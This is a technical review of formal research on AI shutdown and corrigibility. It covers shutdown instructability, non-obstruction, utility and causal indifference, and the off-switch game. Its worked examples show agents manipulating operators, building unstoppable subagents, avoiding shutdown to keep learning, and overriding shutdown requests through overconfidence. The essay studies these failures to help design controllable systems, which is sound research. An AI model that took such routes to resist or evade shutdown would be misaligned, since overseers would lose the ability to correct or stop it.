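The formal uncertainty condition is much stronger than this explanation suggests. As printed, it applies whenever there is any chance that the human asks for shutdown or fails to be vigilant, and it requires that shutdown might still be preferable after anything the agent could observe, including a request to continue. The respect-and-obey chatbot doesn't meet this condition, because a user who asks it to continue must be benefiting. An aligned agent that could never rule out the need for shutdown would have to stop every time, which the ban on indiscriminate shutdown forbids. Taken literally, then,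 the theorem covers only aligned agents that never receive a shutdown request, and these trivially obey all such requests. In the informal argument, the agent needs to be uncertain only after a request to stop, and shutdown counts as necessary when continuing would be worse, whatever the agent plans to do.

### Non-obstruction

In the original chatbot model, the aligned and the instructable policy both give the user 1/2. One way to tell them apart is to change what the human wants while keeping the agent's policy fixed. Carey and Everitt take this test from Alexander Turner, who suggested in 2020 that it captures an underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems. Turner defines an AI as non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if, for each goal in the set, the human is at least as able to achieve it with the AI on as with it off. The human can act differently for each goal, while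 the AI's policy stays the same. An AI that steers the world towards one fixed outcome therefore obstructs people who, without the AI, could have achieved something they like better. Michael Dennis conjectured in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

Carey and Everitt's formal version describes each change by two replacement functions. The function gᵁ gives the human's new utility, and gᴴ gives the rule by which the human now makes requests. For example, someone who comes to like the chatbot might stop asking it to shut down. A policy is non-obstructive with respect to a list of such changes if, after each one,

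E[U] ≥ E[U₀].

Carey and Everitt call this "weakly outperforming" shutdown. Some text copies of the paper have a strict > in Definition 11, but it should be ≥. An agent that always shuts down does exactly as well as shutdown, so a strict inequality would classify it as obstructive. That would contradict their theorem on non-obstruction, since this agent is obedient and ensures vigilance.

### The equivalence theorem

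A change in the human's wishes may also affect how closely they watch the agent, so Carey and Everitt consider only changes that *preserve vigilance*. A change preserves vigilance under a given policy if the human remains vigilant in every circumstance in which they were vigilant before. They prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance.

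To prove this from left to right, suppose an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance. Vigilance still holds after the change, by assumption. Obedience still holds too, because it concerns requests set by intervention, so it doesn't matter how the human now decides what to ask for. The new utility function can't affect obedience either, because utility comes after shutdown in the graph. The benefit proof then gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀] in the changed model.

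For the other direction, Carey and Everitt take an agent that lacks one of the two properties and construct a change that makes it obstructive. If the human is not always vigilant, the new utility function imposes a large penalty whenever the agent continues in a situation where shutdown would have been better. If the agent would disobey some request, the human now makes that request and suffers a large penalty when the agent ignores it. Neither change makes the human less vigilant, and a large enough penalty lowers E[U] below E[U₀].

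Non-obstruction does not guarantee caution, because it compares E[U] with E[U₀] without setting a lower limit on E[U₀]. The agent running the electricity network passes, since −3 is better than −10. This follows from the formal version's baseline, which is the result of shutting the agent down after its first decision. Turner's baseline is never turning the AI on. If life without the network agent is worth 0, the agent obstructs its customers by Turner's standard but not by Carey and Everitt's. A non-obstructive agent that also remained cautious after every change would meet Turner's standard too, if never turning it on is worth 0.

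### A user who only wants to be obeyed

Carey and Everitt use the chatbot to show that a shutdown aligned agent can be obstructive. Suppose the user stops caring whether the conversation is good for them and only wants the chatbot to obey, but still makes requests by the same rule as before. The paper prints the new utility as equal to h, the request itself. This seems to be a slip, because it would give the manipulated user 1/2 on average whether or not the chatbot shut down, whereas the paper reports −1 for the manipulate-and-invert policy and 0 for shutdown. A utility function that fits both the description and the numbers is

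U = +1 if S = H, and U = −1 otherwise.

The table gives the results for each type of user. U₀ is again the utility if an intervention shuts the chatbot down and leaves the request unchanged.

| Policy | L | H | S | U | U₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Respect and obey | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Manipulate and invert | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Manipulate and invert | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

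The respect-and-obey chatbot now gives its users +1 on average, and the manipulate-and-invert chatbot gives them −1. Shutting either one down would give users 0, so the manipulate-and-invert chatbot is obstructive. Users are still vigilant under both policies. Among the manipulated users, for example, only those with L=1 would be better off with shutdown, and they ask for it.

### Whether this favours instruction over alignment

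Carey and Everitt conclude that shutdown instructability preserves human autonomy better than shutdown alignment does. They also think their results vindicate the idea that non-obstruction is a reason to want corrigibility. Their example favors this conclusion, since a user who wants only obedience will prefer an obedient chatbot. Two changes that are more ordinary give a fairer test.

In the first case, users' tastes reverse, so the conversation now harms those with L=1 and benefits those with L=0. All of them reverse their requests to match. In the second case, the user stops paying attention and never asks the chatbot to stop, and the harm from a bad conversation rises from 1 to 3.

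Two more policies are useful for comparison, and neither manipulates anyone. In the first, the chatbot follows its own judgement. It observes L directly and continues only when L=1, whatever the user asks. In the second, the chatbot also observes L, but it stops if *either* L=0 or the user asks it to. The table shows the user's expected utility, and shutdown is worth 0 in every column.

| Policy | Original wishes | Only wants obedience | Tastes reverse | Stops paying attention |
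|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | +1/2 | +1 | +1/2 | −1 |
| Manipulate and invert | +1/2 | −1 | +1/2 | 0 |
| Follow own judgement | +1/2 | +1 | −1/2 | +1/2 |
| Stop for either reason | +1/2 | +1 | 0 | +1/2 |

The advantage of shutting down when told is clearest when users' tastes reverse. The chatbot that follows its own judgement continues with the users who now want it to stop, because L is now a poor guide to what is good for them. The obedient chatbot doesn't need to know about the change, only what the user requests. *Corrigibility Transformation* also cites changes in human preferences as a reason to want corrigible systems. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot also copes with the change, but only because its manipulation still reverses every request. With users whom the manipulation didn't affect, it would stop the good conversations and continue the bad ones, for an average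 of −1/2.

The obedient chatbot does worst when the user stops paying attention, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because the change destroys vigilance. The same change preserves vigilance for the chatbot that follows its own judgement, since that chatbot leaves the user nothing to stop. So which changes the theorem covers depends on the policy, and for an obedient agent it excludes those in which the human stops supervising the agent properly.

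Carey and Everitt acknowledge that some other restriction on the changes might make every aligned policy non-obstructive. They reply that the same restriction would also make every instructable policy non-obstructive, because all instructable policies are aligned. Their reply correctly compares what the two definitions guarantee, but it doesn't show that every instructable agent is safer than every aligned one, and the inattentive user is a counterexample to that claim.

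The test also favours instruction because of how it represents a change of wishes. Only the functions for H and U change, and the agent acts before U is settled, so it can learn of the change only through the request. A real assistant might also learn of it from the person's complaints or later behaviour, but an agent gets no credit here for acting on such evidence. The proof that obedience is necessary also allows any utility function, including those with penalties far larger than anyone would actually suffer from being ignored. An aligned agent might therefore fail the test even if it could cope with every change its users are likely to undergo.

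The chatbot model also leaves out the burden of supervision. Suppose that watching the chatbot lowers the user's utility by 0.1 per conversation, whether or not it stops. Respect and obey then gives the user +0.4 on average. Shutting the chatbot down would leave them at −0.1, so it is no longer cautious and the benefit theorem doesn't apply, although the user still gains. If the loss from watching is more than 0.5, the user would do better not to start the conversation. An agent that shuts down when needed without being watched avoids this loss and, unlike one that waits to be told, helps even when nobody is available to watch.

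The chatbot that stops for either reason is both shutdown aligned and shutdown instructable, and it never does worse than shutdown in the table. But when tastes reverse, half of the users ask it to stop, and it stops for the other half because its judgement is outdated, so nobody gets a conversation they would now enjoy. It could provide those conversations by letting a request to continue override its judgement, but it would then behave exactly like the respect-and-obey chatbot and no longer protect the inattentive user.

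## Making the agent indifferent to the shutdown instruction

Shutdown instructability and shutdown alignment describe how an agent behaves, but not how to build one. The oldest proposals for building such an agent change what it gains or loses when people ask it to stop. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. A very capable AI could defeat this safeguard by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the explosion.

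Indifference would meet two of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set for the button, namely that the agent not prevent a press and not cause one. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the same idea, adds the requirement that the AI want to keep the switch working. An agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch has no obvious reason to want that.

### Instrumental control incentives

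The algorithm that can get more clicks by polarising its users has what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea in terms of whether the agent's choice would matter if it could choose how its decision affects a variable, separately from all the decision's other effects.

To answer this for a variable X, one takes an optimal policy and computes the agent's expected score, R. One then computes it again with X set to X_d, the value that X would have taken under some other decision d, while the rest of the model still receives the agent's actual decision. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, some d makes the two results differ:

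E[R with X = X_d | o] ≠ E[R | o],

where o is what the agent observes. In the simplest case, the agent sets D to 0 or 1, X copies D, and R copies X. The best choice is D=1, which scores 1. If X took the value it would have had under D=0, the score would drop to 0, so the agent has an incentive to control X.

The graph alone can rule such incentives out. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proves that, in a diagram with one decision, some choice of functions creates an incentive to control X if and only if there is a directed path from the decision through X to the agent's utility. Other functions on the same graph may not create the incentive, so when such a path exists, one has to check the specific functions.

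A shutdown problem contains the path D₁ → H → D₂ → S, and an agent whose score depends on whether it keeps running extends this path to its own utility. It may therefore have a reason to influence the request, H. (The theorem covers only one decision, so to apply it here one has to fix the agent's rule for D₂ first.)

D₁ still affects H in the real world after the incentive is removed, so the agent can still change what people ask for as a side effect of doing something else.

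### Choosing a payoff for shutdown

Soares and colleagues combine two utility functions. The agent receives its task utility if nobody presses the shutdown button and a shutdown utility if somebody does. It is difficult to decide how much utility the agent should receive for shutting down.

Suppose the agent can leave its operators alone, persuade them not to ask for shutdown, or provoke them into asking. It gets 10 points for finishing the job and loses 1 for interfering with the operators. The table gives the agent's expected score for different shutdown payoffs. The last column uses the compensating term described below.

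| First action | Chance of request | Task score if not asked | Shutdown pays 0 | Shutdown pays 10 | Shutdown pays 20 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them alone | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Persuade them not to ask | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Provoke them into asking | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 | 9 |

If shutdown pays nothing, the agent does best by persuading the operators not to ask. If it pays 20, the agent does best by provoking them. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens in general, and they give a threshold below which the agent prefers to prevent the press:

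v − pχ/δ.

Here v is the task score after the manipulation, χ is how much the manipulation lowers that score, p is the chance that the button is not pressed without the manipulation, and δ is how much the manipulation raises that chance. In the example, the lower threshold is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75. The same calculation for provoking a request gives an upper threshold of 10.25, so the agent does not manipulate its operators if the payoff for shutdown is between 7.75 and 10.25. The range shrinks as manipulation lowers the task score by less. If manipulation doesn't lower the score at all, only a payoff of exactly 10 works. Soares and colleagues choose this value, the highest task score available when nobody presses the button.

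In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) finds the same balance in a simulated car factory. A petrol car earns the agent 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car earns 1 point. Without lobbying, people press the button after the sixth of 25 steps, but the agent can give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for an earlier or later press. With these rewards, the agent lobbies for delay if it has any lobbying power. Holtman then varies the electric car's reward after the press. At 1.5 points or less the agent still lobbies for delay, at 2.5 or more it lobbies for an earlier press, and at 2 it doesn't lobby.

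The designers would have to set the balancing amount correctly before starting the agent. If people chose it only when they pressed the button, the agent would have a reason to try to influence their choice. Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent can calculate the amount itself.

### The compensating term

Call the task utility Rᴺ and the shutdown utility Rˢ, and let a be the agent's first action. Utility indifference gives the agent

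- Rᴺ if people let it continue (H=1), and
- Rˢ + f(a) if they ask it to stop (H=0),

where f(a) = E[Rᴺ | H=1, a] − E[Rˢ | H=0, a].

The compensating term f takes away what the agent expected to get from shutting down and replaces it with what it expected to get from continuing. The expected score for action a is then

P(H=1) E[Rᴺ | H=1, a] + P(H=0) (E[Rˢ | H=0, a] + f(a)) = E[Rᴺ | H=1, a].

The agent's score no longer depends on the probability of a request. In the example, it scores 10 for leaving its operators alone and 9 for either kind of interference.

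Compensation also works better than a fixed payoff of 10. Suppose an action would ruin the agent's chances of finishing the task and make a shutdown request 99% likely. With the fixed payoff, the agent would still score 9.9 on average for taking that action, almost as much as for doing the task properly. With compensation it would score 0, because f depends on what the task would have been worth after that action.

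Carey and Everitt give the method as a short algorithm with the same f, but the last line, as printed, adds f to Rᴺ in the shutdown case where it should add it to Rˢ. This looks like a slip, since they also state that the agent pursues E[Rᴺ | H=1], which follows only from the version with Rˢ. If stopping has a shutdown utility of 0 and finishing the job after a request is still worth the full task score, the printed formula rewards the agent for causing requests and disobeying them. An agent that provoked a request and then ignored it would average 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × (9 + 9) = 17.1, while one that left its operators alone and ignored any request they made would average 15.

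The correct formula still has a weakness. LessWrong's entry *utility indifference* warns against putting a minus sign in front of a utility function, as f does with Rˢ. If the agent makes shutdown go worse, its compensation goes up by the same amount.

Suppose the agent can delegate its job to a subagent that nobody can stop, which would raise the task score from 10 to 12. The designers set a penalty k for failing to shut down when asked. The unstoppable subagent lowers E[Rˢ | H=0] to −k, but f rises by k and cancels the penalty. The agent scores 12 with the unstoppable subagent and 10 with a stoppable one, however large k is. For the same reason, it won't use any resources to maintain equipment that matters only during shutdown. Carey and Everitt describe such an agent as effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction can't occur.

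The formula leaves another gap because it conditions on H=1 instead of setting it by intervention. Suppose the job is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, and the operators ask for shutdown half the time regardless. The agent's score is 5. If it could arrange for them to ask exactly when the job was going to fail, its score would be 10, although the chance of a request would still be one half. So the agent can gain by changing when people make requests, even though it gains nothing by changing how likely they are to make them. An intervention removes this advantage, because setting H=1 gives no evidence about how the job will go.

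### Causal indifference

*Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes a design that uses interventions. It works as if a hidden mechanism, on very rare occasions, either jammed the shutdown button or pressed it automatically. The agent's utility counts only those occasions. The agent receives its task utility when the mechanism jams the button and its shutdown utility when the mechanism presses it. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference on those occasions, so the agent has no reason to do either.

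Carey and Everitt write the objective without the mechanism. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H=1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H=0)].

The agent has to do well in both cases, so it prepares for both. The unstoppable subagent now scores 12 − k and the stoppable one scores 10, so the agent chooses the stoppable subagent when k is greater than 2. No compensating term cancels the penalty. The agent also has a reason to repair a broken off switch, because a switch that doesn't work would lower its score by k when H is set to 0. Taylor points out that before the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it tends to gather resources and put off important decisions. Gathering resources could be a problem if they belong to someone else.

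Taylor also gives the two cases adjustable weights. Putting nearly all the weight on the task case produces a variant of utility indifference, which suggests why agents using that method neglect to prepare for shutdown.

Causal indifference is a special case of a *path-specific objective*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2022. Such an objective rewards the agent only for effects that travel along approved paths in the causal graph. Here the designers block the path from D₁ to H, so in the model the agent optimises, the request comes from a fixed distribution that its first decision can't affect. That model has no directed path from D₁ through H to the agent's score, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the request.

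An agent that learns over many steps might learn to avoid or seek out interruptions, because repeated interruptions change what it experiences. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) proposed a related property, *safe interruptibility*, which requires that interruptions don't distort what the agent eventually learns to do. They showed that some standard learning methods, such as Q-learning, already have this property and that designers can modify others to have it.

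### Bad bets and backup plans

Taylor presented causal indifference mainly to show two ways it fails. The agent ignores nearly every situation that will actually arise. In the rare situations it considers, the state of the button is unrelated to whether anyone tried to press it, so the agent acts as if this were always true. It might bet at even odds that the button will stay up while an operator is pushing it down, and someone with more ordinary beliefs could profit by taking the other side.

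The other problem is more dangerous. If people try to press the button and find it jammed, they may attack the AI by other means, such as bombs. An attack would be bad for the task, and the agent's utility includes cases where the button jams. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent such attacks in advance, perhaps by manipulating people psychologically.

The graphical test shows that blocking the path from the agent's decision to the button leaves another path open, which runs from the decision to people's wishes, then to their backup plan, and then to the agent's score. The agent is therefore indifferent to the button but not to whether people want to stop it. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but calls this brittle and unrealistic. People would also have to give up their backup plan just when they need it.

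### When indifference makes an agent instructable

Carey and Everitt prove that each method yields a shutdown instructable agent under certain assumptions. In both proofs, the shutdown utility is 0 if the agent stops and −k if it doesn't.

| | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Assumed whenever the agent's first decision is best for the task | Assumed for the policies that the method selects when k is large |
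| Ability to obey | Must survive every first decision that is best for the task | At least one obedient policy must exist |
| Chance of each instruction | Must be above zero under every policy | No condition |
| Caution | Assumed for every policy | Assumed for the policies that the method selects when k is large |
| Result | Weak shutdown instructability | Full shutdown instructability |

Utility indifference needs a much stronger assumption about the ability to obey than causal indifference does. Utility indifference gives the agent no reason to avoid creating a subagent that can't be shut down, so the proof has to assume that the agent can still shut down after any first decision it might choose. Under causal indifference, the agent chooses an obedient policy if one exists. Causal indifference also scores the agent on shutdown requests that nobody would actually make, so its guarantee covers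 those requests.

The proofs derive obedience by making k large. Suppose task scores lie between −10 and 10, and every policy that isn't fully obedient ignores at least 1% of the requests set by intervention. Disobedience can raise the agent's task score by at most 20 points, but it incurs a penalty of at least 0.01k, so any k above 2,000 makes obedience optimal under causal indifference. A suitable k always exists because the model has only finitely many policies. In practice, k may have to be very large, since a policy that disobeys very rarely incurs the penalty just as rarely.

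The proofs derive only one of the three conditions, obedience, from the agent's incentives, and they assume the other two. Carey and Everitt call the main premise a bridging assumption, meaning that it connects indifference to the behaviour they want. The premise is that an agent with no interest in changing the request will leave the human vigilant. This is plausible if the agent would mislead people only to avoid shutdown, but an agent can have many other reasons to mislead them.

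### Manipulation that pays for itself

An example in Carey and Everitt's appendix shows the bridging assumption failing for both methods. The human benefits from the agent's continuing if L=1 and wants it to stop if L=0, with equal probability. Without manipulation, the human requests shutdown exactly when L=0. A manipulated human may fail to do so. The agent's task reward is

R₁ = γD₁ + S,

where D₁=1 means that it manipulates the human, S=1 means that it continues, and γ is any positive number. Manipulation therefore earns γ whether or not it changes the request. For instance, flattery might win a chatbot more attention from its user and also cloud the user's judgement about when to leave.

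The functions printed in Carey and Everitt's diagram don't match their description or their result. They make the request accurate when the agent manipulates and inaccurate when it doesn't, and the human's expected utility under manipulation comes to −1/2, whereas the text reports −1/4. The following functions fit the description and give −1/4:

- H = 1 if L=1, or if the agent manipulates and ε=1. Otherwise H=0.
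- U = S(4L−3), so continuing is worth +1 when L=1 and −3 when L=0.

ε is a coin toss that determines whether the manipulation works. The printed utility is S(3L−4), so this version swaps the 3 and the 4. The swap doesn't resolve every discrepancy, because the text gives the harmful case a utility of −4. The table shows what happens when the agent manipulates the human and then obeys.

| Situation | Probability | Request | Human's utility |
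|---|---|---|---|
| Human benefits (L=1) | 1/2 | Continue | +1 |
| Human wants shutdown, manipulation fails | 1/4 | Shut down | 0 |
| Human wants shutdown, manipulation works | 1/4 | Continue | −3 |

The average is 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4. Without manipulation, an obedient agent would give the human +1/2.

Under utility indifference, the agent compares the task rewards it would get if the human let it continue. It gets γ + 1 if it manipulates and 1 if it doesn't, so it manipulates. Causal indifference leads to the same choice, because manipulation adds γ when H is set to 1 and doesn't reduce the reward when H is set to 0. The agent then obeys whatever request it receives. It is obedient, cautious and has no instrumental control incentive on the request, but the human isn't vigilant.

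Making γ smaller doesn't prevent manipulation. The agent manipulates the human for a gain of 0.001 as readily as for a gain of 1, because the harm to the human doesn't appear in its objective. Penalizing manipulation would require defining it, which indifference was supposed to avoid.

Indifference still helps the human here. If the agent simply maximised R₁ and controlled its own shutdown, it would manipulate the human and never stop, and the human would average (1 − 3)/2 = −1. Indifference raises this average to −1/4 because the agent obeys the shutdown requests that the human still makes despite the manipulation.

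### Holtman's proof and later designs

Holtman makes a stronger claim for indifference. He constructs a safety layer that modifies the reward function of any utility-maximising agent, and proves that the resulting agent meets all five requirements from Soares and colleagues and a sixth of his own. Earlier designs had failed the requirement on subagents. According to Holtman, the agent also gains an incentive to protect key parts of the safety layer.

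The proof uses a very general model in which the state at each step includes everything in the world, and a single function gives the probability of each possible next state. That function covers people, institutions and any machines the agent might build, so the proof doesn't depend on a list of ways an agent might interfere with its button.

The main condition is that the universe is not "hostile", meaning it contains no forces strong enough to break the safety features. An attacker who could disable the safety layer would violate this condition, and Holtman leaves open how to make an agent fail gracefully after a successful attack. His simulated agents also predict the future perfectly by design. This helps reveal bad incentives, because a perfect optimiser will exploit any that exist, but it doesn't test an agent that has learned a mistaken model of its shutdown button or its operators.

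Holtman also acknowledges a case, described in a separate paper, where an agent provably meets all the requirements and is still less corrigible than people would want. The car factory suggests how this could happen. Suppose the agent could run an advertising campaign that sold more cars of every kind and, as a side effect, delayed the public's decision to end petrol production. An indifferent agent would gain nothing from the delay but would still run the campaign for the sales. The five original requirements don't clearly forbid this, because they concern the agent's incentives to cause or prevent a button press, not whether people press the button at the right time.

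*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a similar method to construct goals that accept updates. The agent predicts how much reward each action would earn if it could block updates without losing any reward, and it receives that predicted amount when it accepts an update. Like the compensating term, this removes the advantage of resisting correction. The agent still receives any other reward an action earns, so a chatbot would still be rewarded for flattery that wins it more attention.

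## Deferring because the human knows better

An agent built on an indifference method learns nothing from a shutdown request. Another approach makes the human's utility the agent's objective without telling the agent what that utility is. A request to stop is then evidence that the agent's plan is bad for the human, which gives the agent a reason to comply.

The general form of this idea is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, or CIRL. A human and a machine share one payoff, which only the human knows. The machine tries to maximise this payoff while inferring it from what the human does.

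### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied CIRL to a single decision about shutdown. The agent is considering an action worth V to the human. The human knows V, but the agent has only probabilities for it. The agent moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which pays V.
- It can switch itself off, which pays 0.
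- It can announce its plan and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which pays V, or switches it off, which pays 0.

A human who never errs allows the action when V is positive and stops it when V is negative. Waiting therefore pays whichever is larger, V or 0. Averaging over the agent's probabilities gives

E[max(V, 0)] ≥ max(E[V], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks V could be either positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff.

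An agent that waits for this human is shutdown instructable in Carey and Everitt's terms. It stops when told, the human is vigilant, and caution holds because shutdown is worth 0.

The result depends on the link between V and the human's choice. If lightning hit the switch with probability c, independently of V, the expected value of waiting would be (1−c)E[V]. This is never more than the expected value of the better of acting and switching off, so the agent would have no reason to leave the switch exposed.

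### When the human can err

Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability p and −5 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong choice with probability q in either case. Acting has an expected value of 4p − 5(1−p), and waiting has an expected value of 4p(1−q) − 5(1−p)q.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting | Switching off | Waiting | Agent waits if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.3 | 0 | 1.2 − 4.7q | 25.5% |
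| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.4 − 4.4q | 45.5% |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 0 | 3.8 − 4.05q | 6.2% |
| 0.999 | 3.991 | 0 | 3.996 − 4.001q | 0.12% |

An agent that is 60% sure of its plan defers to a human who is wrong 40% of the time. At 95%, it overrides even a human who is wrong only 10% of the time, because most of that human's mistakes would be stopping a good action. The agent defers most readily when acting and switching off have equal expected value, which happens here at p = 5/9. At that point it defers to any human who is right more than half the time.

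Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who errs less often when more is at stake. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about V follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is then

σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with V, and C is the event that the human overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is what the agent gains from the human's knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if the overrides were random. The agent gains less from the human's knowledge as σ² shrinks, and an agent that is certain of V waits for the human only if the human never errs.

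Two later studies find much the same. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that an agent has less incentive to let an irrational human switch it off if it is too sure of what the human wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the agent estimates the human's utilities from signals the human sends. If the human is boundedly rational, the agent leaves the switch alone only when it is uncertain about those utilities.

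Refusing to defer can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible. Designers could make an agent defer more by giving it more uncertainty than the evidence warrants, but the agent would then be less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the agent can choose from.

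The argument also depends on how the agent makes decisions. If the human is infallible, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of V, so the agent doesn't need to average over its probabilities. This no longer holds if the human might err. An agent that cared only about the worst case would then switch itself off, since a mistaken human could allow an action worth −5.

### Learning from other sources

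In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about V only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because an agent with other sources of information about V might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and decide for itself.

For the agent that is 95% sure of its plan, with a human who errs 2% of the time, waiting has an expected value of 3.8 − 0.081 = 3.719, which is more than the 3.55 from acting at once. Suppose the agent could also find out V for certain by studying the human's records, but only if it kept running. Disabling the switch, reading the records and acting only if V is positive would then have an expected value of 3.8. The agent's uncertainty now gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, which would interrupt its investigation.

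An agent that has finished learning may still be uncertain, but its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to defer. Suppose it is 60% sure that an action is good, and it can learn nothing more from the human's decision. If acting has an expected value of 0.4 and the human stops the action half the time, waiting has an expected value of only 0.2. This is the problem of *fully updated deference*, named after an Arbital entry that Carey and Everitt cite. The agent defers only while it expects to learn something from the human's decision that it can't learn more easily or reliably elsewhere.

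### When the agent's model is wrong

An agent that overrides a fallible human may help them. Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in 2017 that disobeying the human does not lower the expected payoff if the agent has the correct probabilities for the human's values, given the evidence. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when those probabilities are wrong.

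In his example, an agent chooses between a safe job worth 1 and a risky job that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky job at 2 or 54 and always takes it, whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases, the agent is faulty and the risky job is harmful, which contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. The other cases contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

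Letting the human order a shutdown partway through the risky job doesn't help. The faulty agent is uncertain whether the job is worth 2 or 54, but it prefers to continue in either case. It also assumes the human occasionally gives a wrong order, so it can dismiss the request as a mistake. It doesn't consider the possibility that its reward function has the wrong sign.

If programmers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, the human can recommend the safe job and order a shutdown if the agent starts the risky one. The average is then positive again, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But this works only if the agent has to pass through a state where it accepts shutdown orders. If the faulty agent can avoid that state, it will, and the average is negative again.

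Milli and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in which the agent follows orders for a fixed period and checks whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey describes an agent that this check would miss. The agent can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it treats them as the same action. It sees the human choose that action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the agent would permanently ignore shutdown orders. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, verified module that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors.

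### Manipulating the human and decoding the request

Carey and Everitt prove that a CIRL agent is shutdown aligned, meaning that it stops whenever the human needs it to, under four conditions:

- Its observations tell it exactly what the human values.
- Its second decision determines whether shutdown happens.
- The human never requests shutdown when continuing would be better.
- Apart from the human's values, the agent observes everything that the human observes.

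An agent that meets the first condition no longer needs the request in order to learn what the human values. But Carey and Everitt's theorem that an aligned agent is also obedient requires the agent to remain uncertain about those values, so the two results are hard to use for the same agent.

Carey and Everitt's appendix describes a CIRL agent that manipulates its operator because it expects it can undo the effect on the operator's request. The operator prefers option 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability. The agent first decides whether to manipulate the operator, then hears the request and chooses an option. Without manipulation, the operator requests the option they prefer. Manipulation shifts the request up by one for one type of operator (0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, and 2 becomes 0) and down by one for another. In the text, Carey and Everitt describe the second type as always reporting accurately,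 but the policy they give for this type fits a downward shift. The loss below is the same either way.

The following payoffs reproduce their results. Option 0 is shutdown and always has a payoff of 0. Options 1 and 2 give +1 if the operator prefers them and −1 if not. Manipulation adds a small bonus, perhaps because the operator enjoys flattery. The table leaves out this bonus and shows an agent that expects an upward shift and therefore subtracts one from every request.

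| Operator prefers | Request if shifted up | Agent's choice | Payoff | Request if shifted down | Agent's choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | +2/3 | | | −2/3 |

If the agent is right about the operator, it gets 2/3 plus the bonus. If it is wrong, the operator loses 2/3 on average and would have done better if the agent had shut down. An agent that doesn't manipulate and does what the operator asks gets 2/3 with either type of operator, so it doesn't need to know which type it has.

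Carey and Everitt say that the agent manipulates whenever it thinks one type is more likely, but with these payoffs and a bonus of 0.1, manipulation is worthwhile only when the agent is more than 92.5% sure of the type. Such an agent accepts up to a 7.5% risk of serious harm to its operator for a small gain. The less the agent stands to gain, the surer it has to be, so the example is mainly a warning about overconfidence.

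### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets both the agent and the human have private information. They still share a payoff, and the human is rational.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files and knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The agent doesn't know the version, but it can see whether the code it has obtained was written for 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a utility of 0.

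| User's version | Legacy code runs | Modern code runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, a user on version 1.0 faces an average of −1 and refuses, and a user on version 2.0 faces an average of +2 and agrees. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Under the best pair of policies, the agent runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, and the user answers as before. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

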